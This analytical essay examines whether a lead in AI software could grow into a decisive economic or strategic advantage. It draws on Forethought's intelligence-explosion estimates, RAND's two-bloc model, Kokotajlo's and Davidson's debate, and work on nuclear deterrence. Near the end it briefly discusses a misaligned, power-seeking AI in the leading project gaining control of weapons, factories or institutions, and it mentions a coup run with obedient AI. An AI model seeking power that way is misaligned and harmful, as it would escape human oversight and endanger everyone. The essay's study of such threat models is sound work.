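With *b* at 1 and *r* at 2, the follower only doubles its level while the leader improves a thousandfold. With *r* at 0.7, the follower improves about 1,850-fold in that time and nearly catches up. The published intervals for *r* in AI software run from about 0.4 to 3.6, so they cover both outcomes.

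The amount of progress matters as much as *r*. With *b* at 1 and *r* at 1.2, the ratio is 2.9 after tenfold progress, 10 after a thousandfold and 426 after a millionfold. The starting lead matters too. If copying has already cut it to 10 percent, thousandfold progress at the same *r* raises the lead to only 45 percent.

The largest ratios in the table depend on an assumption that is hard to defend. If *b* is 1, an *r* of 2 requires an *a* of 2, but crowding should keep *a* below 1.

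The 0.3 in the last column is the median in Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025). They start from 0.6 to allow for crowding, then halve it because they attribute half of software progress to labour and half to compute for experiments. An *r* of 2 then turns a twofold lead into a sixfold one. Over the plausible range for *r*, from 0.5 to 2.5, the ratio after a thousandfold improvement runs from 1.08 to 8.2. So *r* determines whether the lead widens, but how much it widens depends heavily on *a*, which economists have measured less well.

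Much of the doubt about whether growth accelerates at all comes from uncertainty about how fast efficiency grows. In Tadepalli's simulations, a software intelligence explosion occurred in none of the runs in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth and in 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth. Learning the true growth rate of research staff would remove 11 percent of the uncertainty, and learning any one of the remaining inputs would remove at most 2 percent.

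### How far software can still improve

The formula sets no upper limit on *F*. Davidson and Houlden estimate how much room for improvement there would be once AI could do all AI research. They start from human learning, which takes roughly 10^24 operations over a lifetime. If the first AI able to automate research takes 10^28 operations to train, it learns about 10,000 times less efficiently than a person. Allowing for uncertainty, they estimate that it would be between 100 and a million times less efficient.

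They then estimate how far human learning is from the best possible. A brain processes little data for its size, a researcher spends only part of a lifetime studying anything relevant, and brain cells can't share what they learn the way parts of a neural network can. Multiplying their guesses for such factors gives 4 to 14 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and they cut the top of the range to 10 because some of the factors may overlap. In total, software could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

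The largest factor in this calculation comes from a rule for language models that matches the amount of training data to a model's size. Applied to the brain, the rule by itself suggests a gain of 10- to 100,000-fold, but the brain may not follow it. Forethought also notes that the largest measured improvement in training efficiency was about a hundredfold over three years, so even the low end of the calculation's overall range is 10,000 times larger than that.

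As software approaches the ceiling, Davidson and Houlden reduce *r* by the same amount with each doubling, until it reaches zero at the ceiling. Progress therefore starts to slow long before then. If *r* starts at 1.2, it falls to 1 after a sixth of the doublings. If it starts at 2, it falls to 1 halfway through them. The ratio peaks shortly after *r* falls to 1 and then shrinks towards 1.

The next table shows the highest ratio that a twofold lead would reach under this rule, with *a* at 0.3 and no copying.

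| Starting r | Ceiling at 10^6 times the starting level | At 10^11 | At 10^16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 10 | 51 |
| 3.6 | 27 | About 20,000 | Over a billion |

At the median values, an *r* of 1.2 and a ceiling of 10^11, feedback hardly changes the lead. The ratio peaks at 2.2, when the leader has improved about a hundredfold. A distant ceiling makes little difference when *r* is only just above 1, but an enormous difference when *r* is high. Feedback alone would therefore produce a runaway lead only if *r* is high and the ceiling is distant.

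The result also depends on the unit used to measure software. Forethought counts one doubling of training efficiency as about two doublings in the number of AI researchers, because better training also makes each researcher more capable. A ceiling of 10^11 in training efficiency would then be 10^22 when measured in researchers. The peak would rise only from 2.2 to 2.4 for an *r* of 1.2, but from 10 to about 1,500 for an *r* of 2.

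Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the rule for reducing *r* is a guess. Returns might stay high until software was within a factor of ten of the ceiling, or they might collapse early because further progress needed huge experiments. If *r* stayed at 1.2 for all 11 orders of magnitude and then dropped suddenly, a twofold lead would grow to about 11 to 1 before the leader stalled.

### The jump when AI takes over research

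Feedback changes the pace of research after AI has taken over the work. The switch to AI researchers would also raise the pace, and this could matter more for a lead than *r* does.

Davidson and Houlden imagine a lab replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. They expect software progress to become 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. In a survey they cite, five AI researchers estimated that overall AI progress would become 2 to 20 times as fast, and the average of their answers implies about 10 times for software. When the same researchers estimated each source of improvement separately, the result was 28 times, and a simple economic model gave 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a median below these figures partly because earlier AI systems would already have found the easier improvements.

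They assume that software, measured in units of AI researchers, has recently been doubling every three months. A follower three months behind therefore has half the leader's level. When the leader automates its research, its software starts doubling about every 11 days. The follower reaches the same point three months later, but by then the leader's software has doubled eight more times. The ratio between them has risen from 2 to 256, even with an *r* of exactly 1.

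A speed-up by a factor of *f* raises the starting ratio to the power of *f*. A twofold speed-up would turn a ratio of 2 into 4, and a 32-fold speed-up would turn it into more than 4 billion if the ceiling allowed. The size of the speed-up therefore matters much more than whether *r* is 1 or 1.2.

If AI takes over research gradually rather than in a sudden jump, and each lab's pace depends only on its own software, the lag stays at three months and the final ratio is the same. But a gradual change gives the follower more time to copy the leader. To keep the ratio at 2 after an eightfold speed-up, the follower would have to cut its lag from three months to 11 days. That would be very hard if each round of copying required a long training run, though slow training runs would hold back the leader too.

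Forethought's paper combines all these estimates in simulations, which give roughly a 60 percent chance that software alone would compress at least three years of AI progress into one, and a 20 percent chance that it would compress at least ten. A year of recent progress raises the effective compute behind AI models about tenfold, so three years of progress in one would raise it a thousandfold. If ten years of progress happened in one, a leader six months ahead would have 100,000 times the follower's effective compute.

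These probabilities depend more on judgement than on data. Davidson and Houlden reached their median *r* by starting from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and adjusting it five times. They doubled it to 2.8 because better training makes models more capable, then raised it to 4 to account for improvements after training. Adjustments for fixed compute and for returns that diminish over time lowered it to 1.2. Without the doubling, the same steps would have ended at about 0.6. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the specific numbers.

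### RAND's model of two economies

A software lead matters to a country partly because it affects the economy. The economist Tobias Sytsma built the model in RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* to find out when an early lead in AI would turn into a lasting lead in income. The model simulates two blocs that already have AI able to do any work a human can.

The model tracks three gaps between the blocs: in the quality of their technology (*T*), in how widely they use AI (*U*), and in their AI hardware (*H*). Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio lead, so 0 means that the blocs are level and 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much. The gaps change as follows:

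dT/dt = φ + λ₁T + β min(U, H)

dU/dt = ξ + ρT + λ₂U − τ max(U − H, 0)

dH/dt = ψ + μY + λ₃H

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start, which lasts for 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then fades. A gap shrinks by itself as the follower catches up if its λ is negative, and grows by itself if its λ is positive. The coefficient β measures how much the leader learns from using AI widely, and ρ measures how strongly better technology encourages wider use.

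Hardware limits both processes. The leader learns only from the AI it can run, so the equation for *T* includes a minimum. When the use gap exceeds the hardware gap, τ brings it back down. The income gap, *Y*, affects hardware through μ, because a richer bloc can build more data centres.

When investment responds quickly, *Y* equals T + U if hardware is plentiful and T + H if it is scarce. When investment responds slowly, the gap in ordinary capital such as factories takes years to adjust, and so does part of the income gap.

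After the head start has faded, the lead can widen in three ways.

- **Self-reinforcing technology:** λ₁ is positive, so a bloc with better AI improves its AI faster. This is the model's version of an intelligence explosion.
- **A deployment flywheel:** wider use improves the technology, which encourages still wider use. With plentiful hardware and a negative λ₁, the gaps grow if βρ > λ₁λ₂.
- **A hardware moat:** the leader spends its extra income on hardware, which lets it use more AI and learn more. With scarce hardware and quick investment, the gaps grow if βμ > λ₁(λ₃ + μ).

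If none of these conditions holds, the gaps shrink to zero. Slow investment delays the widening of incomes but can't prevent it when hardware is plentiful.

The flywheel condition can be met with fairly low values of β and ρ. If the technology and use gaps would each shrink at 20 percent a year on their own, the right side of the condition is only 0.04, so values just over 0.2 for both would be enough. RAND allows both to go as high as 1.

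| Parameter | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Technology feedback (λ₁) | −0.30 to 0.50 | Ageing of research knowledge; forecasts of automated AI research |
| Use feedback (λ₂) | −0.36 to −0.09 | Spread of smartphones |
| Hardware feedback (λ₃) | −0.37 to −0.10 | Construction times for chip factories and data centres |
| Learning from use (β) | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
| Effect of technology on use (ρ) | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
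| Hardware bottleneck (τ) | 0.1 to 0.9 | No precedent |
| Income into hardware (μ) | 0.003 to 0.1 | From current cloud spending to wartime mobilisation |
| Head start (φ, ξ, ψ) | 0 to 1 per year each | No precedent |

RAND ran the model 4,000 times, drawing values at random from these ranges and simulating 20 years in each run. The results below show the percentage of runs with each outcome.

| Head start | Investment | Gaps shrink | Gaps grow, income ratio below 100 | Income ratio reaches 100 |
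|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4 | 33.8 | 45.8 |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6 | 37.6 | 38.8 |
| 6 months | Fast | 20.2 | 27.0 | 52.8 |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2 | 33.0 | 44.8 |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6 | 22.8 | 56.6 |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0 | 34.4 | 45.6 |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6 | 16.4 | 62.0 |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2 | 21.4 | 58.4 |

If two blocs start with equal incomes, a hundredfold gap after 20 years means that the leader's income has grown about 26 percentage points a year faster. Technology was self-reinforcing in 96 percent of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap. Another 80 runs reached it through the hardware moat, and only two through the flywheel. The median time to reach it was about ten years with self-reinforcing technology and about 14.5 years without it.

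A longer head start made a hundredfold gap more likely but had almost no effect on whether the gap grew at all. A "diverging" run could still have a very modest lead. In the runs where the gap grew but stayed below a hundredfold, the leader's income after 20 years was on average only 1.3 times the follower's.

### What the ranges decide in advance

The split between shrinking and growing gaps comes almost entirely from the parameter ranges. RAND draws λ₁ uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it is positive in 62.5 percent of runs. The gaps grow in all of those runs, because the other two λs are always negative and μ is never large enough to cancel λ₃.

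In the remaining 37.5 percent of draws, hardware usually becomes scarce. The condition for a hardware moat holds in a little under half of these, so the gaps shrink in about 20 percent of all draws, which is close to the simulated share in every row. The flywheel condition would hold in about 86 percent of the draws with a negative λ₁, so the flywheel is rare in the results mainly because hardware becomes scarce first.

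The results depend heavily on the sign of λ₁. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive value, and 1,942 of those (roughly 78 percent) reached a hundredfold income gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, 82 did (about 5 percent). Someone who gave self-reinforcing technology (a positive λ₁) a 20 percent chance but otherwise accepted the ranges would expect a hundredfold gap in about 20 percent of runs, instead of the reported 39 to 62 percent.

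The gap equations also set no upper limit on growth. With a constant positive λ₁, the technology ratio grows as it did under dx/dt = k x ln x, so R = R₀^(e^(λ₁t)). RAND's equations keep growth between exponential and hyperbolic for 20 years. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord calls this range a narrow zone and warns that crowding or the growing difficulty of finding ideas could easily push growth out of it.

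A λ₁ of 0.5, the top of the range, would turn a twofold technology lead into a ratio with more than 6,600 digits after 20 years. The results don't show this, because every run that passes the hundredfold threshold counts the same, however large the ratio gets. Even without the other loops, a twofold technology lead would pass a hundredfold within 20 years for any λ₁ above 0.095, which is about half of the range. RAND acknowledges in a footnote that the divergence would be finite if followers caught up faster when they were further behind. Followers do this in Nelson and Phelps's copying equation.

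### A steady drift used as a feedback

The upper limit of 0.5 for λ₁ may also come from a confusion between two quantities. RAND starts from a software growth rate of 1.4 a year in logarithmic units, or a doubling every six months. It assumes that automating research makes this four times as fast, adding 4.2 a year. Half of that counts towards the technology gap, and a quarter of the gain remains after copying. This gives 0.53, which RAND rounds down to 0.5.

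RAND calls this figure the "net log growth rate" of the technology gap. It is the amount a leader with automated research would add to *T* each year, whether the gap was large or small. In the model, a constant addition like this belongs in φ, but RAND uses it as λ₁, which the equation multiplies by *T*. The two parameters are easy to confuse because both are measured per year.

A steady addition of 0.5 a year and a feedback coefficient of 0.5 give the same growth rate only when *T*, the natural logarithm of the ratio, is 1, which means a ratio of about 2.7. Over 20 years, the steady addition would multiply the ratio by about 22,000, while the feedback would multiply the logarithm of the ratio by the same factor.

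A steady addition could still produce a hundredfold technology gap if it lasted about nine years. However, RAND's calculation assumes that only the leader has automated its research, so the addition should stop or shrink once the follower automates too. If the follower took two years to do so, the technology ratio would be about 2.9 times as high as before. If the whole effect of automation belonged in φ, the relevant runs would be those with a negative λ₁, about 5 percent of which reached a hundredfold gap.

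Technological progress can still speed up further progress, so λ₁ shouldn't be assumed to be negative. For a small lead, the copying threshold gives λ₁ = *s* *g* − *c*, where *s* is the feedback exponent, *g* is the growth rate and *c* is the copying rate. With Forethought's medians, *s* is 0.05 and *g* is about 22 just after automation. If copying halves a lead every year, λ₁ is about 0.4, near the top of RAND's range. If *r* is 0.86 instead of 1.2, *s* is −0.05 and λ₁ is about −1.8, far below the bottom of the range.

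RAND's upper limit may be reasonable for an explosion, even though its derivation is doubtful. The lower limit seems too high for AI, because at −0.30 the follower needs 2.3 years to halve a technology gap. Keeping λ₁ constant for 20 years is a bigger problem. At the growth rate just mentioned and a ceiling of 10^11, *r* would fall below 1 after about two months, and the feedback would then start to shrink the lead.

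### Acting early

RAND also tested what a follower could do. It took the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, went back to the point where the leader's income was five times the follower's, changed some of the parameters, and reran the model from there. One set of changes, called full-stack denial, slows the leader's research and hardware investment. The other, called ecosystem containment, limits how widely the leader's AI spreads in other markets. The table shows how often each set prevented a hundredfold gap within the 20 years.

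| Policy | Strength | Prevented, self-reinforcing technology | Prevented, other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3% | 30% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6% | 68% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6% | 15% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19% |

Success rates against self-reinforcing technology are low partly because the changes are small. Even strong denial lowers λ₁ by only 0.06, when λ₁ can be as high as 0.5. A policy that halved λ₁ might do much better, though RAND doesn't describe such a policy.

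When technology was self-reinforcing, strong denial worked about 25 percent of the time if the follower acted early, twice as often as when it acted at a fivefold gap. RAND concludes that weak action taken early beats strong action taken late. That is hard to reconcile with the runs without self-reinforcing technology, where strong denial at a fivefold gap still worked 93 percent of the time and timing made little difference at first. Early weak denial would have had to work almost every time to do better. These percentages also come from only about 80 runs.

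The general case for acting early is sounder than these particular numbers. If a gap grows faster as it widens, the same reduction in the leader's growth helps the follower more when the gap is small. But the follower has to recognise this feedback before it can respond, and a hyperbolic lead looks almost stable until late. The follower may also be unable to carry out full-stack denial, because the policy includes controls on advanced chips, and in the rivalry between the United States and China the leader and its allies hold most of these.

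RAND presents the results as a study of how competition could work rather than as a forecast. The model leaves out third countries and alliances, and it assumes that AI can replace human workers completely and that its owners keep it under control. RAND finds that if AI were less able to replace workers, the size and timing of the income gap would change, but a lasting gap would still be possible. The model covers only the gap in income and doesn't convert it into military or political power.

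## Judging whether a widened lead is decisive

A leader whose technology is a hundred times better than the follower's may still be unable to dominate anyone. Bostrom uses "decisive strategic advantage" to mean the ability to take over the world, and a large technology ratio provides that ability only if it lasts long enough for the leader to use it. RAND's narrower term, "decisive economic advantage", also refers to lasting gaps.

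### How long a large ratio lasts

Suppose two developers follow the same growth equation, one a fixed time behind the other, and the leader reaches a ceiling. The follower reaches the same ceiling after that lag, and the ratio between them returns to 1. A leader that was six months ahead therefore keeps its lead for six months after its own progress stops, however large the ratio was at that point, or for less time if the follower can copy it.

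If the leader stops improving, how much of its lead time is useful depends on the shape of growth. If both developers had been improving a thousandfold a year, with the follower six months behind and still improving at that rate, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is 32 when the leader stops, 10 after two months, 2 after nearly five, and 1 after six.

The leader keeps its advantage longer under hyperbolic growth, because the follower makes most of its progress at the very end. In the earlier example with *s* = 1, the leader started 10 percent ahead, and the ratio reached 101 once the leader had improved a thousandfold. Suppose the ceiling is at that level and one unit of time is five years, so that the lag is six months. The ratio first passes 10 about two and a half weeks before the leader reaches the ceiling. It is still 51 three months after the leader stops, and it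 drops below 10 about two and a half weeks before the follower reaches the ceiling. A lead of at least tenfold thus lasts about six months, the same as the lag.

A temporary lead can have permanent effects if the leader uses it to get something the follower can't recover by catching up, such as territory, control of a government or most of the world's factories. Anyone arguing that a lead would be decisive therefore has to show that the leader could do this while the lead lasts.

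### Thirty years of progress in a few months

In a 2019 post, Kokotajlo estimates how long a lead would have to be to be decisive. He starts from Christiano's slogan that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo claims that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have defeated the entire world of 30 years earlier. For example, the best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he thinks the Germany of 1939 would have beaten the whole world of about 1910. If a 30-year lead was enough then, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough at the faster pace. He put the chance that a single AI project could gain a decisive advantage at 30 percent or more, even if progress was gradual.

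The historical claim is easier to accept for a battle between two fleets than for conquering the world, which also takes soldiers, fuel and administrators, and Kokotajlo says he is not a historian. But the reasoning about time is sound if dominance requires a certain ratio between the leader and its rival, because the lag needed to produce that ratio is inversely proportional to the growth rate.

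The leader would also have to keep its lead for several years. Kokotajlo argued that leaks and spying would not speed up as research did, because people would still be doing them. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built a bomb four years later than the United States. He also expected little pressure to sell discoveries early, since DeepMind was then losing about a billion dollars a year with its parent company's support. That evidence is out of date because the leading labs now depend on customer revenue to help pay for chips.

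In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), Kokotajlo explains that he had mistakenly treated a lead in hoarded ideas as a lead in time when assessing decisive strategic advantage (DSA). He compares the projects to two identical cars that accelerate up a motorway ramp three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars, and the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically.

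If all progress were public and became ten times as fast, a one-year lead would shrink to about five weeks. Those five weeks would contain as much progress as the year had before, so the leader would be no closer to dominance. If every project instead relied only on its own ideas, the lead would still be one year, and that year would contain ten years of progress at the old pace. Whether a gradual acceleration makes a lead decisive therefore depends on how much of its progress the leader produces itself.

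Kokotajlo still thought a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough for a decisive advantage, and that leads of this length were fairly common. But he told one commenter that the corrected argument led to "something close to the opposite conclusion". He guessed, without deriving the figure, that a corporation doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. The labs' growing secrecy has since made the original argument somewhat stronger.

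In his self-review, Kokotajlo also narrows his disagreement with Christiano. Christiano had agreed that a major power could pull ahead technologically and win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company wouldn't have to fight a government if it could take one over through lobbying, activism and "some skullduggery".

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

In a 2025 essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson asks whether a country could become dominant through economic growth alone, without war. Once AI and robots can do all the work, a country can spend its output on making more of them, and they produce more output. Davidson expects this feedback loop, combined with existing feedback loops, to make growth superexponential, though he notes that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth significantly.

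At today's 3 percent growth, a country whose output is 50 percent larger than a rival's is about 14 years ahead. If both countries follow the same accelerating path, the leader is still 14 years ahead when output is doubling every two years. At that rate, output doubles seven times in 14 years, so the leader produces 128 times as much as the rival, or more than 99 percent of their combined output.

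This calculation treats each country as self-contained. Countries that trade with each other grow more like a single economy, so the United States, with about 25 percent of world output, could face a trading bloc with the other 75 percent. Under the hyperbolic equation with *s* = 1, the American share would fall to 17 percent when the bloc had doubled its output, and to below 5 percent when the bloc had grown tenfold. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country or bloc must start with more than half of world output.

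Davidson thinks a lead in AI could take a country past that point. Britain's share of world output rose from 1 percent in 1500 to 8 percent in 1900. US output is now a third of the rest of the world's, and an eightfold increase in that ratio would give the United States 73 percent of world output. The same calculation gives China two thirds. The comparison is loose because Britain started from a tiny base and took four centuries. AI might also produce a much smaller multiple, and if the ratio only tripled, the United States would have exactly half of world output.

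A group of allies might start with more than half of world output. Davidson's rounded figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to 50.5 percent, so losing any one member would put the bloc below half. Such a narrow majority would also take a long time to become decisive. With *s* = 1, a bloc that starts at 50.5 percent has to grow about 400-fold before it produces 90 percent of world output, while a country that starts at 73 percent has to grow only about fivefold.

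The leader may still depend on trade, since no country can currently make everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level, which leaves their shares of world output unchanged. If the economy is doubling every few weeks or months, the leader soon recovers, and threatening to stop trading might win it a deal that preserves its majority of world output. It could also reduce its dependence on trade gradually.

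The assumption that both sides lose the same share of output is convenient but may not hold. If a country with 60 percent of world output cut its production to a third and everyone else's only to a half, the two sides would produce the same amount. A leader in AI could easily lose the larger share, since so much of the chip supply chain is abroad.

Davidson takes most seriously the objection that other countries would copy American technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would have strong reasons to sell their services abroad. Their systems would, for example, show German workers how to build robots in German factories, and those robots would then build more robots there. Buyer and seller would both gain from each deal, but other countries would also learn from it, which would reduce America's future share of output. To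 protect that share, the US government would have to ban many such sales or charge foreigners for the knowledge, which would make the country poorer in the short run.

Davidson doubts that a country with competing companies and liberal values would do this by default. He thinks a small group might, if it had seized power in a coup and used obedient AI to run the government and the economy. An American-led bloc might also do it to outgrow authoritarian countries, by extending existing chip export controls, and a Chinese-led bloc could do the reverse.

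If 51 of 100 equally rich people can outgrow the other 49, they set a precedent for 26 of the 51 to later outgrow the remaining 25. People who foresee this might refuse to join the first group. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold a group together, and that a national government could stop part of its own economy from splitting off. But a bloc of allies, which he considers the group most likely to outgrow the rest, has no common government, so it would have to rely on ideology or on AI that made its members' promises enforceable.

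Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to prevent copying, and he doesn't know whether it would. The conclusion also assumes that growth stays superexponential for long enough.

Another argument is that a temporary lead could become permanent if the leading country used it to claim resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that had temporarily reached 90 percent of world output would lose that share once it hit the limits of technology and others caught up. But if it had first claimed 90 percent of the solar system's resources, other countries could not erase its lead just by matching its technology. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60 percent of output could claim much more than 60 percent of the resources.

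### Would six months be enough?

Kokotajlo disagreed with Davidson about copying. He argued that when one country is progressing at 100 times the normal pace, people elsewhere will still need months to take apart a new product and work out how to make it, and by then it will be obsolete. He added that spying will get harder once no human knows the important secrets. Six months of military progress at that pace would equal about 50 years at the normal one. He thought that even a country as small as Israel could outgrow the world with a six-month lead, provided nobody attacked or blockaded it.

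Davidson replied that copying a design is also research, but with more clues, so AI should speed up copying at least as much as invention. This is true if both sides have similar AI, but Kokotajlo had in mind a follower with much weaker AI or none. Davidson accepted that the gap could then be very large. He estimated that in a fast software explosion, a six-month lead might mean a millionfold difference in effective compute, perhaps equivalent to having a thousand times as many researchers who also think four times as fast and are much smarter.

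Davidson argued that a software explosion has to end, and that some months later other countries will have AI that is about as good. If industry still has many years of growth ahead, they have time to catch up. Kokotajlo accepted that this might follow if industrial growth came later and took many years. But he expects the software explosion and industrial growth to overlap, so that the leader has more than half of the world's useful industry before its rivals' AI catches up. He also expects the leader to use its temporary superiority to sabotage its rivals.

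Kokotajlo himself qualified the small-country example. He thought that if Israel had 5 percent of the world's compute and the United States had more than ten times as much, the United States would catch up quite fast. The scenario works only if the small country somehow keeps its software lead despite having far fewer chips.

Davidson calculates how quickly a single company's industry would have to grow to overtake the rest of the world's. Suppose the company has a monopoly on the best AI, owns $1 trillion of robots, factories and other physical capital, and has nine months before a rival catches up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital. The company would have to double its capital every month, which would give it $512 trillion after nine months. If its capital doubled once a year, it would have only about $1.7 trillion.

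Davidson expects a doubling time of about a year when AI first matches human workers, and he originally bet against the company. He later added that the nine months should start at the end of the software explosion, when the company's AI would be much better at designing robots. He then found success more plausible, but still bet against it in the exchange with Kokotajlo.

Suppliers might also refuse to help the leader. ASML, for example, could wait six months and work with the follower if the leader offered too small a share of the profits. Kokotajlo thought the leader could buy ASML, bribe its staff or pay its suppliers to work for the leader instead. Davidson answered that ASML's factories contain many years of its suppliers' output, and that replacing them would take months even with much better AI. That delay could determine whether a six-month lead is decisive.

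### Software leads and industrial leads

Much of this disagreement is about doubling times. A six-month lead puts the leader ahead of the follower by a very large ratio if the quantity doubles every few days, but by a small one if it doubles every few years.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how long industrial output would take to double once AI can do the work people do. He used US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, along with data on their equipment and buildings, to calculate how fast a fully automated economy could reproduce itself using 2017 production methods. Output would double about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays. If people consumed half of the output, it would double every 20 months.

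Those figures describe an economy that is already full of robots. Binder finds that, starting from today's economy, total production would take several years to double and electricity generation would take about four years. The software figure below uses the 11-day doubling time from Forethought's estimates and assumes that progress hasn't yet slowed.

| Lead in | Doubling time | Ratio from a six-month lead |
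|---|---|---|
| Software, just after AI takes over research | 11 days | About 100,000 |
| Industry, at the speed Davidson's company needs | 1 month | 64 |
| Fully automated industry, as estimated by Binder | 1 year | 1.4 |
| Electricity, at the start of the build-out | 4 years | 1.09 |

A country could therefore have software about 100,000 times better than its rival's but only slightly more electricity. Better software would help it build faster. Binder's calculation leaves out this effect because it assumes no new technology. But the leader would still have to make the machines, and the machine tools needed to make them are in short supply.

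Binder's economy also differs from Davidson's in that it grows exponentially while technology is fixed, so a two-year head start gives four times the production and that ratio stays constant. Davidson's argument requires technology to keep improving as output rises. Binder expects this to happen within a few doublings, because AI researchers would by then vastly outnumber human ones. But if the first doublings take several years, a follower six months behind in software has plenty of time to catch up before the ratio of outputs starts to grow.

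The leader in software may not become the leader in industry. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?* (2026), Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill consider whether an authoritarian country could lose the race to human-level AI but win the race to build an automated economy. A government that can direct investment and override local objections might build factories and power stations sooner. Binder likewise expects that if the United States gave up the technology and China didn't, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base.

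### From output to power

The same podcast suggests that twice a rival's output could be equivalent to 30 years of technological advantage, enough for military dominance. This holds if better technology has doubled output every 30 years and the leader's extra output also comes from better technology, but not if the leader just has more people or more copies of the same machines. For example, a country with twice as many automated factories can make twice as many drones, but the drones won't be 30 years more advanced.

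*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a lead in software could produce military power more directly. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of developing and building military hardware by about a factor of ten by the mid-2030s, even without better robots. A leader could then afford defences and surveillance that have so far been too expensive, and a rival's nuclear weapons might no longer deter the leader.

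The financial accounts of two rocket companies that Pimpale uses as evidence suggest a smaller saving. Research and administration make up roughly half to two thirds of their spending, and the rest goes on making their products. If AI made all the research and administration free and changed nothing else, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold reduction would also require much cheaper components, assembly and testing. Pimpale expects AI to reduce some of these costs, but they include the physical work that is slowest to automate.

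Nuclear weapons also weaken the link between economic size and power. In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States can't force Russia to give way on matters Russia considers vital. Between nuclear powers, he argued, the outcome depends less on resources than on which side is more willing to risk escalation. Davidson has acknowledged that leaving this out of his essay was an oversight.

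Winter-Levy and his co-author Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, think AI could make a country's deterrent vulnerable for a time if the leader turned AI progress into a military advantage faster than its rivals could adapt. Rivals would see satellites, sensors or missile defences being built and have time to respond, but they might not notice that the leader had become much better at analysing intelligence it already collected. An advantage in software could therefore be harder to counter, even though it would be easier to lose.

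A country can have such an advantage and not use it. The United States had nuclear weapons for four years before the Soviet Union did and never used the monopoly to impose its will on the world. Winter-Levy attributes this partly to leaders' fear of starting another war and their belief that the public would not accept an unprovoked attack. He also mentions Vietnam and Afghanistan, where the United States lost despite having far better technology than its opponents.

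An AI system that sought power for itself might not share these inhibitions, and Kokotajlo is mainly concerned about a misaligned AI in the leading project, rather than a government that wants to conquer others. Such an AI would still need to gain control of weapons, factories or institutions, and would have the same limited time to do it.

Armed forces are slow to adopt new technology even when their governments are willing. They have to test it, train people to use it and rewrite their plans, and a president would have good reason to distrust a system that nobody could test against a real opponent. If adoption takes a year and the follower is six months behind in software, the follower will match the version that put the leader ahead before the leader's forces can use it. The leader would keep its military advantage only if it was still improving by then, or if its AI had also made adoption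 much faster.
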